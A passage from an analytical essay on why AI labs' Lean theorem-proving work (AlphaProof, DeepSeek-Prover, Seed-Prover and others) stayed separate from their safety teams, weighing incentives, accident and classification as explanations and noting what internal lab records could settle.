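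Axiom Math, which Karina Hong founded in 2025, raised $200 million in March 2026 in a round led by Menlo Ventures, according to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*. Its agents then translated a 7,654-page online reference work on algebra and geometry into about 16 million lines of Lean. Hong presents the result as a reliable library for future AI agents to build on. According to e15, Axiom is worth $1.6 billion and its competitor Harmonic $1.45 billion, and both want to apply automated checking to financial transactions or chip designs. Metz adds two more start-ups, &Truth and Logical Intelligence, and says Anthropic and OpenAI hope to verify software with Lean.

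In a single funding round, Axiom raised more than twice the £59 million budget of ARIA's whole Safeguarded AI programme. Private money for provers was therefore plentiful when ARIA, a public funder of AI safety work, stopped paying for its own. ARIA had predicted that the capabilities would arrive without its funding, and investors have helped make that true.

The labs' own software projects don't clearly fit a revenue motive. DeepMind charged Signal nothing, and Anthropic worked on free, open-source libraries. Both labs may have been advertising a future product, or responding to the rise in AI-assisted hacking that their own models had contributed to. Either motive would produce the same announcements, and some of the same products as a safety motive. Amazon's cloud division already sells formal verification to customers as protection against AI agents that make mistakes, e15 reports. This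 commercial product resembles the gatekeeper ARIA had hoped for.

### DeepSeek, ByteDance and Kuaishou

If incentives led the labs to their mathematical targets, companies with other origins should have chosen them too, and several Chinese companies did. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, built the DeepSeek-Prover series of Lean provers. Ji and colleagues describe how the second version splits a hard theorem into subgoals, and report that DeepSeek ran the reinforcement learning on a model with 671 billion parameters. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built Seed-Prover, which also writes its proofs in Lean. With a companion system for geometry, it proved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad, the same contest that OpenAI and DeepMind attempted with proofs written in prose.

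Kuaishou's prover is the same kind of work that OpenAI and Meta had done, with the same subject and the same measures of success. Its best version solved 78.2 per cent of miniF2F's test problems with up to 128 attempts each, while Meta's system had solved 41.0 per cent with 64 attempts in 2022. Ji and colleagues begin by saying that formal proof gives mathematicians and engineers assurance, but their experiments involve only mathematics, and no part of the design is meant for software.

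A hedge fund's offshoot and two social media companies converged on the same targets as Google and OpenAI. Automatic scoring and publicity were available to every company, and they can explain this without assuming that safety leaders, or the interests of a few founders in California, steered the provers towards mathematics.

The cases are less independent than they look, though. miniF2F, the benchmark the Chinese companies adopted, came from researchers who worked with OpenAI's prover. Kuaishou started from models that DeepSeek and another group had already trained, and used Anthropic's Claude to repair failed proofs. Companies that copy each other will choose the same targets even if the original choice was an accident.

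It also tests only why the labs chose mathematics. Explaining why provers and safety research stayed apart would require a company that had a strong safety team but organised its work differently. Anthropic comes closest among the labs in the table, since its red team used Lean for FlashProve, but even there a different group of researchers proved Fermat's Last Theorem.

### People who moved between the fields

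The researchers' careers give the accident explanation real support. Irving and Kohli each worked on both theorem proving and safety, in opposite orders. Samuel Albanie worked on AlphaProof and is a core contributor to DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, as is Jonah Brown-Cohen, one of Irving's co-authors on debate. The two communities were small, and their members evidently knew about each other's work.

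Researchers who moved between theorem proving and safety rarely took their methods with them. Irving's debate scheme used no proof assistant, and AlphaProof used none of Kohli's interval bounds. If individuals were the main link between the fields, a move like Irving's should have led to a safety team with its own prover, but no lab reported one.

The pattern would also be unlikely by chance alone. Of seven efforts to prove mathematics in a proof assistant (Google's, GPT-f, Meta's, AlphaProof, Nexus, OpenAI's recent Lean work and Anthropic's Fermat proof), none started in a safety team. If each had a one-in-three chance of starting in one, the probability of this would be (2/3)⁷, or about 6 per cent. The one-in-three figure is invented, and the efforts influenced each other, so the true probability could be much higher. A smaller chance would also raise it, but then something other than accident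 would have to explain why safety teams were so unlikely to start such work.

Accident is better at explaining details. Policy does not seem to explain why Selsam reported the kernel bugs, or why FlashProve came from cryptographers who happened to work with a red team. Whether a particular safety use of proof happened seems to have depended on who was around. This is an inference from author lists and release notes, which show who did the work but seldom why.

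### Whether the label needs a cause

On the correct classification view, labs file theorem proving under reasoning because it belongs there. OpenAI gave this reason in 2020 when it wrote that progress in proving was progress in reasoning. Yang and colleagues similarly call mathematical problems a proxy for a broad range of reasoning and planning tasks. On this view, all the provers in the first, third and fourth rows of the table are capability research.

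There is less evidence that proving theorems is a general skill than there is for calling it capability research. In 2025 and 2026 the labs showed that general models become good at proving theorems as they improve, but they published much less evidence that training on Lean proofs makes a model better at other things. Anthropic has said that Claude finds new mathematics more easily when it can test ideas in Lean, but this concerns using Lean as a tool rather than training on it, and only within mathematics.

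AlphaProof Code is the hardest case for the correct-classification explanation, because researchers who had worked on Nexus produced a proof that Signal's protocol resists every attacker in the formal model. That proof is a safety measure under DeepMind's own safety plan, which includes using AI to strengthen society's defences and gives the rapid patching of critical infrastructure as an example. It is also one under Omohundro's narrower version of provable safety, which is about infrastructure that withstands AI attacks. Defenders of the explanation can answer that protecting an encryption library is computer security and not AI safety, so DeepMind was right to publish it as research, but both accounts treat such work as safety. FlashProve did go to a team that studies the dangers of AI, as the explanation predicts.

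Calling theorem proving capability research also doesn't explain why safety teams didn't use it. Programming is a general skill too, and safety researchers write programs every day. Classifying GPT-f as capability research would not have prevented OpenAI's prover-verifier team from using a proof kernel as a source of reliable labels.

### Predictions that overlap

Incentives and correct classification are hard to tell apart because they predict the same teams, subjects and measures. Yang and colleagues give both in one passage, writing that language model makers have often highlighted their success on mathematics problems, partly because such problems stand in for reasoning in general and partly because mathematics underlies so much of science. A company could sincerely believe this and also know that the results attract publicity.

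The labs' return to Lean in 2026 is the best case for separating the incentives explanation from the classification one. By then OpenAI had strong reasoning models that needed no proof assistant, so a lab that cared only about reasoning had less reason to use one. OpenAI still attached Lean proofs to its published results, mostly for readers who would otherwise have doubted them. That favours incentives, but only modestly, because Claude's use of Lean as a working tool points the other way.

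Strategy and incentives overlap as well. Shah and colleagues prefer measures that fit the way labs already train models because powerful AI may come soon, partly because the labs are competing to build it. Their preference is a considered judgment by safety researchers, but commercial pressure helped create the conditions in which it makes sense. Published documents can't show how DeepMind's safety team would have ranked formal proof if it had expected powerful AI to be thirty years away.

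### Evidence only the labs hold

The published papers are consistent with three explanations: OpenAI's safety team considered using a prover and refused, it asked for one and didn't get it, or nobody raised the question. A few internal documents would do more to settle this than further reading of the papers. The most useful would be OpenAI's planning records from 2018 to 2020, when Irving's debate work and GPT-f were under way in the same company.

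DeepMind's records could show what Shah and colleagues meant by theoretical guarantees, and whether anyone from the safety team advised on AlphaProof Code. Anthropic could name the team that worked with Theorem, and OpenAI could name the team where Selsam found the kernel bugs.

Knowing safety teams' computing budgets would also help distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI promised its Superalignment group a fifth of its computing power and never delivered it. A team in that position might not have used theorem provers because it lacked the computing power to run them, but its published work would look the same as if its leaders had rejected formal proof.
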